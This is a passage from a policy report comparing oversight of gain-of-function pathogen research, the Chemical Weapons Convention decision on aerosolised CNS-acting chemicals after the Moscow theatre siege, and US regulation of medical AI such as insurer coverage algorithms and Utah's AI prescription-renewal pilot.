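| How H7N9 bird flu could evolve to spread through the air | 2018 | Acceptable with changes | NIH released the money in 2019 |
| How bird flu viruses spread among mammals | 2018 | Acceptable with changes | NIH released the money in 2019; support ended in August 2020 |
| A network of flu research and surveillance centres | 2019 | Enhanced-pathogen parts not acceptable | NIH funded the rest until March 2021 |
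| Not disclosed | 2024 | Enhanced-pathogen parts not acceptable | NIH funded none of it |

The first two projects had passed peer review in 2013, before the pause stopped them. They were delayed by more than four years, and the panel's review took up only the last part of that time. The panel agreed that no safer method would answer the same questions equally well, but asked for changes to increase the benefits and reduce the risks. NIH wrote those changes into the terms of the awards.

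The four cases show that the panel could refuse proposals and that its approvals came with conditions, but they are too few to show how strict it was. Even if they had been drawn at random from a large pool of similar proposals, two refusals out of four would give a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 93% for the true refusal rate. In fact, officials at the funding agency had picked them.

Outsiders also can't learn much from the panel's two refusals, even though these are its most informative decisions. ASPR doesn't publish proposals that the government declined to fund, so a scientist planning a similar experiment can't see what the panel found unacceptable. There may be a good reason for this, since a rejected proposal could itself show someone how to do a dangerous experiment.

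The record also cannot show whether the panel prevented an outbreak. A laboratory accident bad enough to start a pandemic might happen once in many decades, if ever, so a few years without one would be likely even with a bad panel or no panel.

### The projects nobody referred

The panel saw only the proposals that funding agencies referred to it, and agencies were supposed to refer a proposal if they "reasonably anticipated" work with an enhanced pathogen. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) found that the department had set no standard for what that phrase meant. Two officials could read the same proposal and disagree about whether to refer it. GAO concluded that the department could not be sure it was reviewing every proposal it needed to. Agencies chose to refer four projects, but nobody knows how many they should have referred.

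Critics of the research are sure the true number is higher. Britschgi (2025), in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*, complains that the panel never saw the coronavirus experiments at the Wuhan institute. Britschgi also writes that the panel let almost everything it did see go ahead unchanged, but ASPR's record contradicts this.

Clearer drafting would have helped, but the next policy was no clearer to the people who had to apply it. In October 2024, Gillum, Knight and Vogel brought together 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers to discuss that year's policy (*Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives*, 2025). The participants supported its goals but found key terms undefined. One said that the staff responsible "literally don't know how to apply this", and another worried that two institutions would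 apply the same rules differently.

According to GAO's 2023 report, officials also deliberately kept SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes Covid, off the select agent list, though it was an obvious candidate. They told GAO that listing it would have imposed reporting and inspection duties on the clinics and laboratories that were diagnosing and treating patients. The law let the department waive those duties in an emergency, but only for 60 days, so the department had to choose between controlling research on the virus more tightly and sparing the people caring for the sick the extra duties. In June 2023 it asked for authority to grant broader exemptions. This is the closest case in the life science record to the nurse's pump, where the same restriction protects patients and hinders their treatment.

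### Forty projects at once

The P3CO panel reviewed projects one at a time, whereas NIH stopped about 40 at once in 2025. In May of that year, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend dangerous gain-of-function research until a new policy was ready. The following month, NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) announced that the agency would terminate such work in countries of concern, or where oversight was poor, and suspend the rest. NIH would accept no requests for exceptions. Grant holders had until 30 June to check their own work for anything NIH had missed.

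The suspensions followed in July. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on HIV and tuberculosis, counted at least 22 tuberculosis projects among them. It also described a letter to the White House in which Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension.

Tuberculosis was a surprising target, because it spreads slowly and doctors can usually cure it with antibiotics. The wording of the order probably explains why it was included, since 12 of the 22 projects came under the clause on resistance to treatment. To learn how the tuberculosis bacterium survives a drug, scientists often have to find the genes responsible. Altering those genes, or growing the bacteria alongside the drug, can produce a resistant strain. According to Treatment Action Group, other suspended studies aimed to weaken the bacterium. A few projects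 studied the antibodies that people make against deadly viruses and did not use pathogens directly.

NIH and its critics give different accounts of who drew up the list. Staff at NIAID, the NIH institute for infectious diseases, searched its projects for any that might fall under the order, then removed those they considered safe. In a statement reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH said the staff had "inappropriately" made that assessment and Memoli corrected them by ordering the full list. Treatment Action Group, relying on the *Washington Post*, says Memoli overrode the agency's experts and added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that they had found safe.

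These accounts agree on most of the facts but differ on whether the staff should have been making judgements at all. NIH's own notice suggests that they should, because it suspended projects "meeting the definition" of dangerous research, and somebody had to decide which projects met it. NIH's answer is that the pause was temporary and the real decisions would come later, under the new policy. That answer is weaker because the White House missed its September 2025 deadline for the policy by more than ten months.

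Some of the strongest supporters of a crackdown were also unhappy with the list. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers and a fierce critic of gain-of-function research, had called the executive order a "major step". But almost none of the suspended projects involved viruses. Ebright told Britschgi that the officials in charge of virology had failed to report the dangerous projects in their portfolios, and that dozens of studies on SARS, MERS and bird flu belonged on the list. If that is right, the pause stopped a good deal of low-risk work and missed much of the work that had prompted it.

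Researchers objected mainly that the pause was too broad. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2025) wrote to NIH on behalf of 40 organisations that the stop-work orders covered tuberculosis experiments which laboratories had done safely for more than 40 years. The signatories argued that this research already faced heavy scrutiny and that halting it would delay new drugs and diagnostic tests. Many of them represent people whose income comes from such grants, but that doesn't invalidate their point about tuberculosis.

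The government's main argument was about accidents. When Trump signed the order, NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, said this research does not protect people from pandemics and could cause one if a pathogen leaked. That argument is serious for an airborne flu virus but much weaker for tuberculosis, which already makes over ten million people ill each year. A leaked strain that resisted the main drugs would be dreadful for anyone who caught it, but unlikely to spread through a country the way a new flu could.

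Delay also does harm, although the harm is hard to measure. Tuberculosis killed about 1.3 million people in the year before the suspensions, according to World Health Organization figures that Treatment Action Group cites. Most of the suspended projects were basic science, years away from any treatment, so nobody can say how many deaths a delay of a year or two might add. The people harmed are tuberculosis patients, most of them in poor countries, who had no part in the decision.

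### Reactions to the ban

The policy of July 2026 gave critics like Ebright much of what they had asked for, including an explicit ban and penalties for breaking it. Bhattacharya defended it in the *Wall Street Journal*, arguing that funding agencies would no longer judge their own projects. This addresses a weakness in P3CO, where the agency that wanted to fund a project decided whether the panel would review it. CIDRAP also quotes the health department's promise to keep supporting vaccines, treatments and diagnostic tests.

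Sara Reardon's July 2026 report for *Science*, which 虎嗅网 republished in Chinese, gives the fullest account of the reaction. Marc Lipsitch and Gigi Gronvall both expect the vague wording to discourage research that carries almost no risk of causing disease. Gronvall, who thinks the Trump administration treats scientists as the enemy, adds that scientists often do experiments because they can't predict the results. That is a strong objection to making applicants certify the likely outcome in advance.

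Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology similarly fears that scientists will come to worry more about the consequences of doing the research than about the public health benefits of the results. Segal also told CIDRAP that the policy was a step towards holding other countries to American safety standards, and would rather the government fund safe laboratories and training than prohibit the work. In its formal statement, ASM (2026), the society complains that the policy now labels as "dangerous" some research that scientists have carried out under the existing safety rules.

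Much depends on the new review body, but little about it is public. The government has promised to publish its members' names and to include experts in molecular biology, biosafety and law enforcement. The deadline for setting it up is 18 October, counted from the day the White House approved the policy. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, counts from the release of the text on 28 July, which would make it 26 October. ASPR says that a federally funded research and development centre will run the body. Such centres are outside organisations, often non-profits or universities, that work for the government under long-term contracts. This would make the reviewers somewhat independent of the agencies, though the government would still fund them. ASPR says further details will come at "a later date", and its page for the 2026 reviews lists no decisions.

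The delay prolongs the earlier suspensions. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says the pause will end once agencies have published their guidance and a review system is in place. NIH cannot process the projects it flagged until then. By late November 2026, those projects had been on hold for about sixteen months, and no reviewer had ruled on whether any of them was dangerous.

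### Known risks and disputed benefits

Whether all this was worth it depends on what the research was going to produce. GAO tried to find out in its January 2026 report, using 11 publications from the scientific literature, a handful of policy reports and interviews with eight experts. Seven of the eight said the research had advanced knowledge of how pathogens work, although one of the seven called the advances incremental. Seven also agreed that it carries risks of accident or misuse, while the other expert thought people exaggerate those risks because they distrust scientists.

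The experts split four to four on whether the research benefited vaccines and treatments. One who saw a benefit said that researchers had used such methods to grow the Covid virus quickly in cells and test whether a vaccine worked. An expert on the other side replied that companies develop vaccines against threats found in nature, and that nobody knows whether a strain made in a laboratory will ever appear outside it.

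This dispute is partly about what counts as a benefit. Supporters count findings that add to general knowledge and may later help someone develop a drug, while opponents count only work that led directly to a product. The opponents' test seems too strict for science in general, because most basic research would fail it. It is easier to defend when the experiment itself could start a pandemic, because the benefits must then outweigh a specific danger, and a vague hope of future usefulness may not be enough.

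The evidence of harm is limited too. None of the publications GAO reviewed identified an illness or outbreak that had definitely come from this kind of research. One expert said it had caused Covid "beyond a reasonable doubt", while another thought a laboratory accident was possible but other explanations were also plausible. The agreement GAO found on the risks is therefore about what could happen, and eight people chosen partly for their range of views can't settle how likely it is.

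H5N1 may eventually provide a better test. The virus has spread among American dairy cattle since 2024, and GAO had counted 41 human cases linked to the herds by December 2025. The strain shows adaptations for spreading between mammals, and researchers are checking its genes for further changes that would help it spread between people. Two publications in GAO's review described the ferret experiments as valuable because they had identified mutations of that kind. If such a change appears and health officials recognise it early enough to contain an outbreak, Fouchier and Kawaoka will be able to point to a direct benefit of their work. Two other publications expressed doubt that this sort of research can do much to predict outbreaks.

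## What was decided about medicines that can subdue people?

The American reviews dealt mostly with germs that might spread to strangers. A dispute among the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention is closer to the case of the nurse's morphine pump. It concerns drugs that act on the central nervous system, such as anaesthetics and opioids, which are known as CNS-acting chemicals. Doctors give them to patients every day, and police could use them to put a room full of people to sleep. In 2021, after more than ten years of argument, the members restricted one way of using these drugs but did not restrict the drugs themselves.

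### Judging a chemical by its purpose

The convention came into force in 1997 and has 193 members. It lists dangerous chemicals to help inspectors decide what to check, but its ban on chemical weapons also covers many chemicals that are not listed. The key definitions appear in *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021), a decision of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the treaty. A toxic chemical is any chemical that can kill people or animals, injure them permanently or disable them temporarily by interfering with how their bodies work. Morphine and the chlorine used to disinfect tap water both meet this definition. A toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a purpose the convention allows, such as medicine, farming or research, and the types and quantities fit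 that purpose.

Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. A hospital with a month's supply of fentanyl, a strong opioid painkiller, easily meets it. A police depot holding a hundred kilograms could hardly claim the drug was for pain relief. The condition about types and quantities matters because it gives inspectors, who can't see intentions, something they can check.

The American lists cover only the drugs their drafters included. The criterion also avoids this weakness, because it brings a new sedative under the convention as soon as a chemist makes it.

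The convention permits toxic chemicals for "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes", but the scope of this exception is disputed. Police use tear gas under it. The convention defines such riot control agents separately, as chemicals that quickly irritate the senses or disable people and whose effects disappear soon after exposure ends. But the word "including" suggests that law enforcement covers more than riot control, and perhaps allows chemicals other than tear gas. Government officials and independent experts were still divided at a Red Cross meeting in 2012, according to the ICRC's *Incapacitating Chemical Agents* (2013). Some thought the exception covered only riot control agents, while others thought it might extend to anaesthetics. The disagreement did not extend to war, where the convention bans both.

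According to the ICRC's report, there is no scientific distinction between "incapacitating" and lethal agents, and some of the anaesthetics that governments have considered for incapacitating people are as toxic as some chemical warfare agents. The report therefore rejects the suggestion, often made by supporters of the wider reading, that incapacitating agents are a milder class of chemical.

### The theatre siege

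On the evening of 23 October 2002, more than 40 armed Chechen separatists took over 900 people hostage at a musical in Moscow's Dubrovka theatre. They rigged the building with explosives, placed 18 suicide bombers among the audience and demanded that Russian troops leave Chechnya. Early on 26 October, Russian security forces pumped a narcotic into the auditorium through the ventilation. Within minutes most of the bombers were unconscious. A special squad stormed the building and shot them, and no bomb went off.

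More than 730 hostages came out alive. Investigators counted 129 dead by the end of the year, about one hostage in seven, and only four of them had died of bullet wounds. The government has never revealed the formula it used, but outside scientists believe it contained drugs related to fentanyl.

Survivors and relatives of the dead sued Russia. The European Court of Human Rights' judgment in their case, *Finogenov and Others v. Russia* (2011), is the fullest public account of the rescue. The court applied the right to life in the European Convention on Human Rights and did not rule on the weapons treaty. Russia argued that the gas had not directly caused the deaths, because the victims were already ill or weakened by the siege. The judges found it "unthinkable" that 125 people of different ages and states of health had died of earlier health problems in the same place at almost the same time.

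They nevertheless accepted the decision to use the gas. An explosion would probably have killed everyone in the hall, the separatists' demands were unrealistic, and the authorities had good reason to think that storming the building was the lesser evil. The gas was dangerous, but it left the hostages a high chance of survival, which depended on how well the rescue went.

The rescue went badly. Planners had prepared for a bombing, so they reinforced the hospitals mostly with surgeons and parked bulldozers nearby. The bulldozers then got in the way of the ambulances. The security service apparently told the doctors nothing about the gas until the evacuation was almost over. The evacuation began at least an hour and twenty minutes after the gas went in, and unconscious people kept breathing it in the meantime. Rescuers laid many of them on their backs, where they could choke on their tongues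 or vomit. Naloxone, which reverses the effects of opioids, ran short, and about 60 of the dead arrived at hospital with no sign that anyone had treated them. One bus carried 22 people in critical condition and only one paramedic. One hospital received 213 victims in half an hour, while another, 20 metres from the theatre, received far fewer than it had planned for.

The European Court of Human Rights held that the poor preparation of the rescue breached the Dubrovka hostages' right to life. It found a further breach in the investigation, which had never obtained the gas's formula from the security service or questioned most of the people in charge. Russia had to pay about 1.25 million euros, according to *Strasbourg Awards Dubrovka Hostages $1.6M* (Odynova, 2011).

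The weakest part of the judgment is its approval of the gas. The judges didn't know which drug the security forces had used and said they could not evaluate the dose, so they could not tell whether a safer drug or a smaller dose would have worked. The government had not disclosed the type or quantity of the drug, and the treaty's test depends on both.

### Why a safe dose is not safe in a crowd

An anaesthetist treats one patient at a time, after asking about weight, illnesses and other medicines. They can give the drug in stages, watch its effect and stop. If the patient stops breathing, as often happens with strong opioids, a machine breathes for them. Much of the drug's safety therefore depends on the anaesthetist and the equipment.

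*Central Nervous System Acting Chemicals* (2017) collects the findings of the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, including three reasons why the safety margin shrinks in a crowd. The drug spreads unevenly through the air, people differ in how they respond to it, and it may need to work fast. The effects of these three problems multiply when they occur together.

Suppose that for any given person the fatal dose is $k$ times the dose that knocks them out. The hardiest person in the hall needs $r$ times as much as the most sensitive. The worst seats receive $s$ times as much as the best ones. And because the drug has to act before a bomber can react, and people go on inhaling it once they are asleep, everyone takes in $t$ times more than they would if someone could stop at the right moment. To knock out the hardiest person in the least affected seat without killing the most sensitive person in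 the worst one, the drug needs

$$k > r \times s \times t$$

If $r$ is 2, $s$ is 3 and $t$ is 2, a drug that gives an anaesthetist a comfortable tenfold margin will kill somebody, because the crowd needs a margin of more than twelvefold. These numbers are illustrative, and the margin needed in a real hall could be much larger. A smaller dose would protect the most sensitive hostage but might leave a bomber awake.

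Both failures occurred in Moscow. The government told the court that it had based the dose on an "average person's reaction". Some hostages stayed awake and walked out of the theatre, while others in the same hall died.

In 2003 the advisers thought it unlikely that anyone would find a compound with a sufficient safety ratio. In 2010 they reviewed attempts since the 1950s and found no chemical that could disable people almost instantly, for some hours, without risk to health. In 2012 they rejected the term "non-lethal" for such agents, because the toxicity of any chemical depends on the dose. They also warned that drug companies' toxicity data often come from small rodents, which respond very differently from larger species to drugs like fentanyl.

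These findings show that such weapons will kill some of the people they are meant to save. A government that expects a bomb to kill everyone might still accept those deaths, as the court did. The scientific case against these weapons is therefore strongest for ordinary policing and weakest for emergencies like the one in which Russia used one.

### The decision of 1 December 2021

Switzerland first raised the matter formally in 2008, and Australia joined it in pressing for action in 2014. They later drafted a decision with the United States, which the OPCW's Executive Council recommended in March 2021. When the full membership voted on 1 December, 85 states were in favour, 10 were against and 33 abstained, according to the official record, OPCW (2021). The opponents included Russia, China and Iran. India, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa were among those that abstained.

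Under the decision, the aerosolised use of CNS-acting chemicals (their release as a mist of fine droplets or particles) is "understood to be inconsistent with law enforcement purposes". Police who spray an opioid into a building can therefore no longer rely on the law enforcement exception. The decision states that it does not address other permitted purposes. It is explicitly based on the current state of science and asks the advisers to keep watching for changes.

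Its effect is easiest to see by following a single drug, fentanyl, through several uses.

| Use of fentanyl | Position after the decision |
|---|---|
| An anaesthetist injects it before an operation | Allowed, as before |
| A patient inhales it as a painkiller | Allowed, as before |
| A university studies how it slows breathing | Allowed, as before |
| Soldiers spray it in battle | Banned, as before |
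| Police spray it into an occupied building | No longer counts as law enforcement |
| Police fire it in a dart | Not covered; the old dispute continues |

The members restricted one way of delivering the drug for one purpose. They did not restrict the drug itself, research on it or the work of anaesthetists. The American funding ban of July 2026, by contrast, can stop an experiment whatever the scientist intends. A contagious virus can do harm as soon as it escapes, but fentanyl has to be delivered to its victims. Doctors have no need to fill a building with it, so the members could restrict that method with almost no loss to patients.

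### Russia's objections

Russia argued that the draft decision could hurt patients. In *Statement by H.E. Ambassador A.V. Shulgin*, Shulgin (2021) told the Executive Council that a hospital anaesthetic device would count as a chemical weapon under the draft because it gives patients a drug as an aerosol. He also predicted that ordinary medicines would become "dual-purpose goods" needing export licences. Before the final vote, the Swiss ambassador replied in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Heinz Walker-Nederkoorn* (Walker-Nederkoorn, 2021) that the decision creates no new obligations and does not restrict research or medical and pharmaceutical uses.

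The text supports the Swiss position on hospitals. It treats a device as a weapon only if it was specifically designed to cause death or other harm through the chemical's toxic properties, and an inhaler for surgical patients does not fit that description. The worry about trade is harder to dismiss, since a nervous exporter may ask for paperwork that no rule requires, but the decision adds no drug to the convention's lists.

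Russia's objection about definitions was stronger. The decision does not list the chemicals it covers, and Shulgin called it "a pig in a poke". After the vote, he told TASS, the Russian state news agency, that about 10,000 substances could fall under it. The Russian Federation's *Questions and Answers Regarding the Proposal to Prohibit the Aerosolised Use* (2021) adds that any chemical affecting the senses also involves the central nervous system, through the nerves that lead to it. On that view, even tear gas might qualify. The decision partly answers this objection by using the scientific advisers' description of these chemicals, which act primarily on the central nervous system and usually have effects beyond temporary irritation. That description separates fentanyl from tear gas, although chemists could still argue about cases in between. A closed list would have settled those arguments,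 but a laboratory could have evaded it by altering a molecule.

The same Russian paper argues that police have no alternative to an inhaled drug when they must disable terrorists quickly and reversibly. This is the serious case for keeping the exception wide. It is hard to reconcile with another passage, where Russia complains that Western research into incapacitating chemicals as police weapons contradicted the convention, because such chemicals meet its definition of chemical weapons. If so, the gas used in the theatre would seem to meet that definition too.

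The remaining objection is legal. In Iran's *Joint Statement on behalf of 4 Delegations* (2021), China, Iran, Russia and Syria said that the decision changed the treaty, which only a formal amendment can do, and therefore had no legal effect on them. Supporters answered that they were only explaining what the treaty already meant. But members had disagreed about that meaning, and the 85 states in favour were fewer than half of the membership. Their vote carries political weight, but it doesn't prove what the other members agreed to when they joined. Even France, explaining its vote in favour in its *Statement by the Delegation of the French Republic to the OPCW* (2021), asked for further talks to bring the two sides closer.

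The United States had a more practical reason for wanting the decision. The State Department said some countries were using the law enforcement exception to hide weapons work, according to the Lokmat Times' *Nations vote 85-10 for ban on developing Aerosol nerve agents*. It also said the vote had effectively ended the exception. That overstates the result, since police can still legally use tear gas, and other ways of delivering a sedative remain in dispute.

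### Darts, gases and air blowers

Some of the sharpest criticism of the decision comes from its supporters. Crowley and Dando (2024), two University of Bradford researchers, call it a significant advance in *Central Nervous System-Acting Chemical Agent (CNSAC) Weapons*, a submission to the treaty's members, but also list what it leaves out. The decision covers only aerosols, so it excludes true gases, as the scientific advisers had pointed out in 2022. It also excludes drugs delivered by a dart or by a projectile that breaks on impact, and weapons that attack a part of the body other than the central nervous system. Because it refers to devices "specifically designed" to cause harm, it may not cover an ordinary air blower that somebody fills with a sedative.

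These omissions do not make darts or gases legal. The convention's purpose test still applies to them, but the old argument about what law enforcement allows does too. Crowley and Dando want the members to rule out every means of delivery and every toxic chemical that acts on a vital process in the body. They also ask for a definition of CNS-acting chemicals and an indicative list. They agree with Russia at least on the need for a definition.

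They also found no clear process for putting the decision into practice. Russia and its allies still opposed the decision at the treaty's review conference in May 2023 and rejected any reference to it in the text under negotiation, according to FDD (2023), a hawkish Washington think tank.

### A use that someone has to see

A rule that bans only certain uses of a substance leaves it in circulation, so finding it proves very little. Smallpox in an unregistered freezer is a violation in itself, but hospitals keep fentanyl for medical use. Inspectors who find it there need some other sign of what it is for, such as an implausible quantity, a spraying device or a victim.

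The scientific advisers saw this problem in 2012, when they urged the OPCW to develop ways of detecting such drugs in samples, in case it had to investigate an alleged attack. Members can also put formal questions to one another. France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom did so in March 2026, and Russia answered on 13 March, as the OPCW's *Circulation of the Response by the Russian Federation* (2026) records, although the covering note does not identify the subject. But a government must suspect something before it can ask, and poisoning one person out of public view leaves far less evidence than gassing a theatre. Murdering an opponent with poison was already illegal under any reading of the convention. Britain has sanctioned two Russian research staff over a poison dart frog toxin, which it blames for the death of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny in 2024, according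 to The Jerusalem Post's *UK sanctions Russians involved with chemical weapons that killed Navalny*.

Few uses of a drug could be more visible than the one in the Moscow siege, which had hundreds of witnesses and cameras outside the doors. The government still kept the formula secret and destroyed all the working papers of the team that ran the operation, so the judges had to reconstruct the rescue from video recordings, post-mortem reports and ambulance crews' testimony.

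A hospital ward offers much less evidence. A nurse might turn up the morphine at night because a patient keeps calling out, or a care home might sedate a resident for the convenience of its staff. The facility normally stocks the drug, a doctor has prescribed it, and the dose may be within the normal range. Only the reason for giving it has changed, and the patient or resident, who is best placed to object, is asleep.

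## What may AI systems do to patients?

A nurse who sedates a patient for convenience can lose their licence. Medical AI has no licence, so American regulators have had to fit it into rules written for devices, doctors and insurers. Which rules apply depends largely on how much the system decides. Many systems only advise clinicians, while others rank patients or help insurers refuse to pay for their care. A few are allowed to act, including one in Utah that renews prescriptions.

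AI systems with more power over patients don't always face stricter checks. Software that marks a possible tumour for a radiologist to look at needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. But the FDA doesn't review software that an insurer uses to predict when a patient should leave a nursing home.

### Who gives permission

The FDA treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software that gives clinicians recommendations, as long as they can check the reasoning for themselves. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images or advises patients directly. By mid-2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI, most of them for reading scans. In January 2026 it relaxed its policy on tools that offer a doctor a single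 recommendation, provided only one option makes clinical sense.

The same law exempts administrative software, including programs that determine eligibility for benefits or use past claims to predict how much care people will need. State insurance regulators and Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, set the limits on these programs instead. Insurers also influence which authorised devices doctors use, because hospitals are slow to buy tools that insurers will not pay for.

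State boards license people and can discipline a doctor who follows bad advice from a computer, but they have no established way to license the computer. Until recently this hardly mattered, because a licensed person always made the final decision.

### Advice that doctors come to rely on

The best evidence for AI as an adviser comes from breast screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of about 106,000 women. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is normal there. In the other, software scored each image for risk and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists then read the images with the highest scores, one read the rest, and radiologists made every final decision.

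Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with the software and 73.8% without it, and the software did not increase false alarms. Earlier results from the trial showed that the software cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

In the trial, a cancer counted as missed if it was found between screenings. Radiologists caught 338 cancers and missed 82 with the software, and caught 262 and missed 93 without it. The two groups were almost the same size, so they should have had about the same number of cancers, yet the total was 65 higher with the software. Radiologists using it must have found some cancers earlier than they otherwise would have, and perhaps some that would never have caused any trouble. The number of missed cancers is therefore a better guide to the benefit than the detection rate. It was 12% lower in the software group, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Even by this measure,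 radiologists using the software did at least as well, with much less work.

The trial tested radiologists while the software was working. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) suggests what may happen when doctors have to work without such software. The study covered four Polish centres that had begun using AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors were all experienced. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to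 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

The doctors may have lost some of the habit of searching for themselves. But the study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, including those with AI, against 795 in the earlier one, so the doctors may simply have been busier. They also found adenomas in only about a quarter of the patients they examined with AI, below their rate before AI was introduced. If lost skill were the whole explanation, the AI should have made up for it in those patients. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of procedures.

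The result is a reason to keep measuring how well doctors work without AI, though it doesn't justify removing software that helps them. But if the effect is real, patients lose a protection they probably don't know they had, because a hospital can switch off a faulty system only if its doctors can still do the job without it.

### Refusing care

Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in a fall in 2022. He had a private Medicare plan with UnitedHealthcare. According to a lawsuit that his family and others brought in 2023, the insurer paid for 19 days of therapy in a nursing home, then decided he could safely go home. His doctor disagreed. The family appealed, lost, and paid roughly $12,000 to $14,000 a month for his care until he died in July 2023.

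The plaintiffs in the lawsuit allege that UnitedHealthcare overruled doctors using estimates from nH Predict, a program from a company with the same owner as the insurer. The program estimates how long a patient will need care by comparing them with millions of earlier patients. UnitedHealth, the parent company, replied that the program is a guide to help families and care providers plan. It said the program does not make coverage decisions, which follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's insurance plan. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims but let the claim for breach of contract proceed, because the plan documents had promised that clinical staff and doctors would make these decisions.

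The plaintiffs also allege that patients who appeal such refusals win more than 90% of the time. They estimate that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, and those people probably have the strongest cases, so the 90% figure can't be applied to all refusals. But if so few people appeal, a mistaken refusal will usually stand. Delay also favors the insurer, because a frail patient has only days to find the money or leave.

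A US Senate subcommittee's *Refusal of Recovery* (2024) found that the share of requests for care after a hospital stay that UnitedHealthcare refused rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while the insurer was automating more of the process. The timing suggests that automation contributed, but the insurer could have become stricter without any software.

Since 2024, Medicare has required private plans to base coverage decisions on each patient's circumstances. An algorithm may assist, but a plan can't end someone's care on its prediction alone, and a qualified clinician must review refusals on medical grounds. California passed a similar law, in force since 2025. Such rules work only if the clinician is free to disagree with the algorithm. The news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers at UnitedHealth's subsidiary wanted staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the length the program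 predicted. When employees are held to that target, the prediction in effect determines the decisions they sign.

Since January 2026, government contractors in six states have used AI to help decide whether traditional Medicare will cover certain treatments. Only a clinician may refuse coverage, but the contractors earn a share of the money they save Medicare.

### How Utah's pilot renews a prescription

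In October 2025 Utah's AI office signed an agreement with Doctronic, a New York start-up whose AI system would renew prescriptions for residents with chronic conditions. The service started quietly in December, and in January the Utah Department of Commerce described it as the first state-approved programme of its kind in the country (*Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, 2026).

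The signed contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), describes how the system handles a request. The patient opens an account, proves their identity through an outside company and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system matches the names and looks up the patient's latest prescriptions on Surescripts, a national network for prescription records. It then asks the patient what the drug is for, whether it is working, what side effects they have noticed, what else they take, and whether their health has changed.

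If the answers fit the clinical guidelines, the system renews the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days and sends the order to a pharmacy, labelled as coming from an AI. The system can't start a new drug or change a dose. If something looks wrong, it passes the case to a doctor. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists can send a renewal back to a doctor.

Doctors check the system's work less as the pilot proceeds. For the first 250 patients, a Utah doctor must review every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, doctors review every renewal afterwards. From then on, they review 5 to 10% of renewals each month.

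Utah had to suspend some of its rules to allow this. The state's licensing division promised not to enforce the ban on unlicensed practice against the system's renewals. It also promised not to discipline a doctor simply for being the named prescriber, provided the doctor has no direct contact with the patient. Patients can still sue Doctronic.

The FDA's position is less clear. It would normally regulate software that deals directly with patients, but it has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Utah and Doctronic argue that prescribing is part of the practice of medicine, which the states regulate. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, points out that a bill in Congress would let AI systems prescribe with state approval, which suggests that federal law doesn't clearly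 allow it yet.

### A list of permitted drugs

Doctronic may renew prescriptions only for the 192 drugs (usually reported in the press as 190) on a list attached to the agreement. Most are common treatments for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. The list leaves out injectable drugs, short courses of antibiotics and controlled substances, which include opioids, most strong sedatives and the usual drugs for ADHD. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reported that painkillers were excluded too, but the list includes ibuprofen and naproxen.

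This list, like the lists of dangerous pathogens, bases its restrictions on hazard, and its drafters also missed some dangers. Members of Utah's medical and pharmacy boards objected to several drugs on the list, and in May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) proposed removing flecainide, which treats an irregular heartbeat. The office also proposed extra questions and regular doctor's visits for people taking the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban.

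According to the same memo, the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory tests, but the memo also calls for laboratory results from patients who take those blood thinners or the diuretic chlorthalidone. The danger depends on the patient's kidneys as well as on the drug, so no list of drug names can sort such drugs properly. For the same reason, renewing lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug, should depend on the patient's blood pressure. Drug Topics (2026) quotes the objection that a pharmacist can measure blood pressure but the AI system can't.

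The ban on controlled substances excludes many of the drugs best suited to subduing someone. But the law controls drugs mainly because people become addicted to them or sell them, so several sedating drugs remain on the list, including hydroxyzine, promethazine and doxepin, which can leave an older person drowsy and confused. The system couldn't start sedating anyone with them, because a human must have prescribed the drug first, but it could prolong sedation that a doctor would have stopped at the next visit.

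The list also includes donepezil and memantine, which treat dementia. The system relies on patients to report their own side effects and changes in health, which can be hard for someone with dementia. A relative could answer for them, but that relative would also be the person most able to abuse the arrangement. A doctor who sees the patient might notice such abuse.

### What 91% and 97% measure

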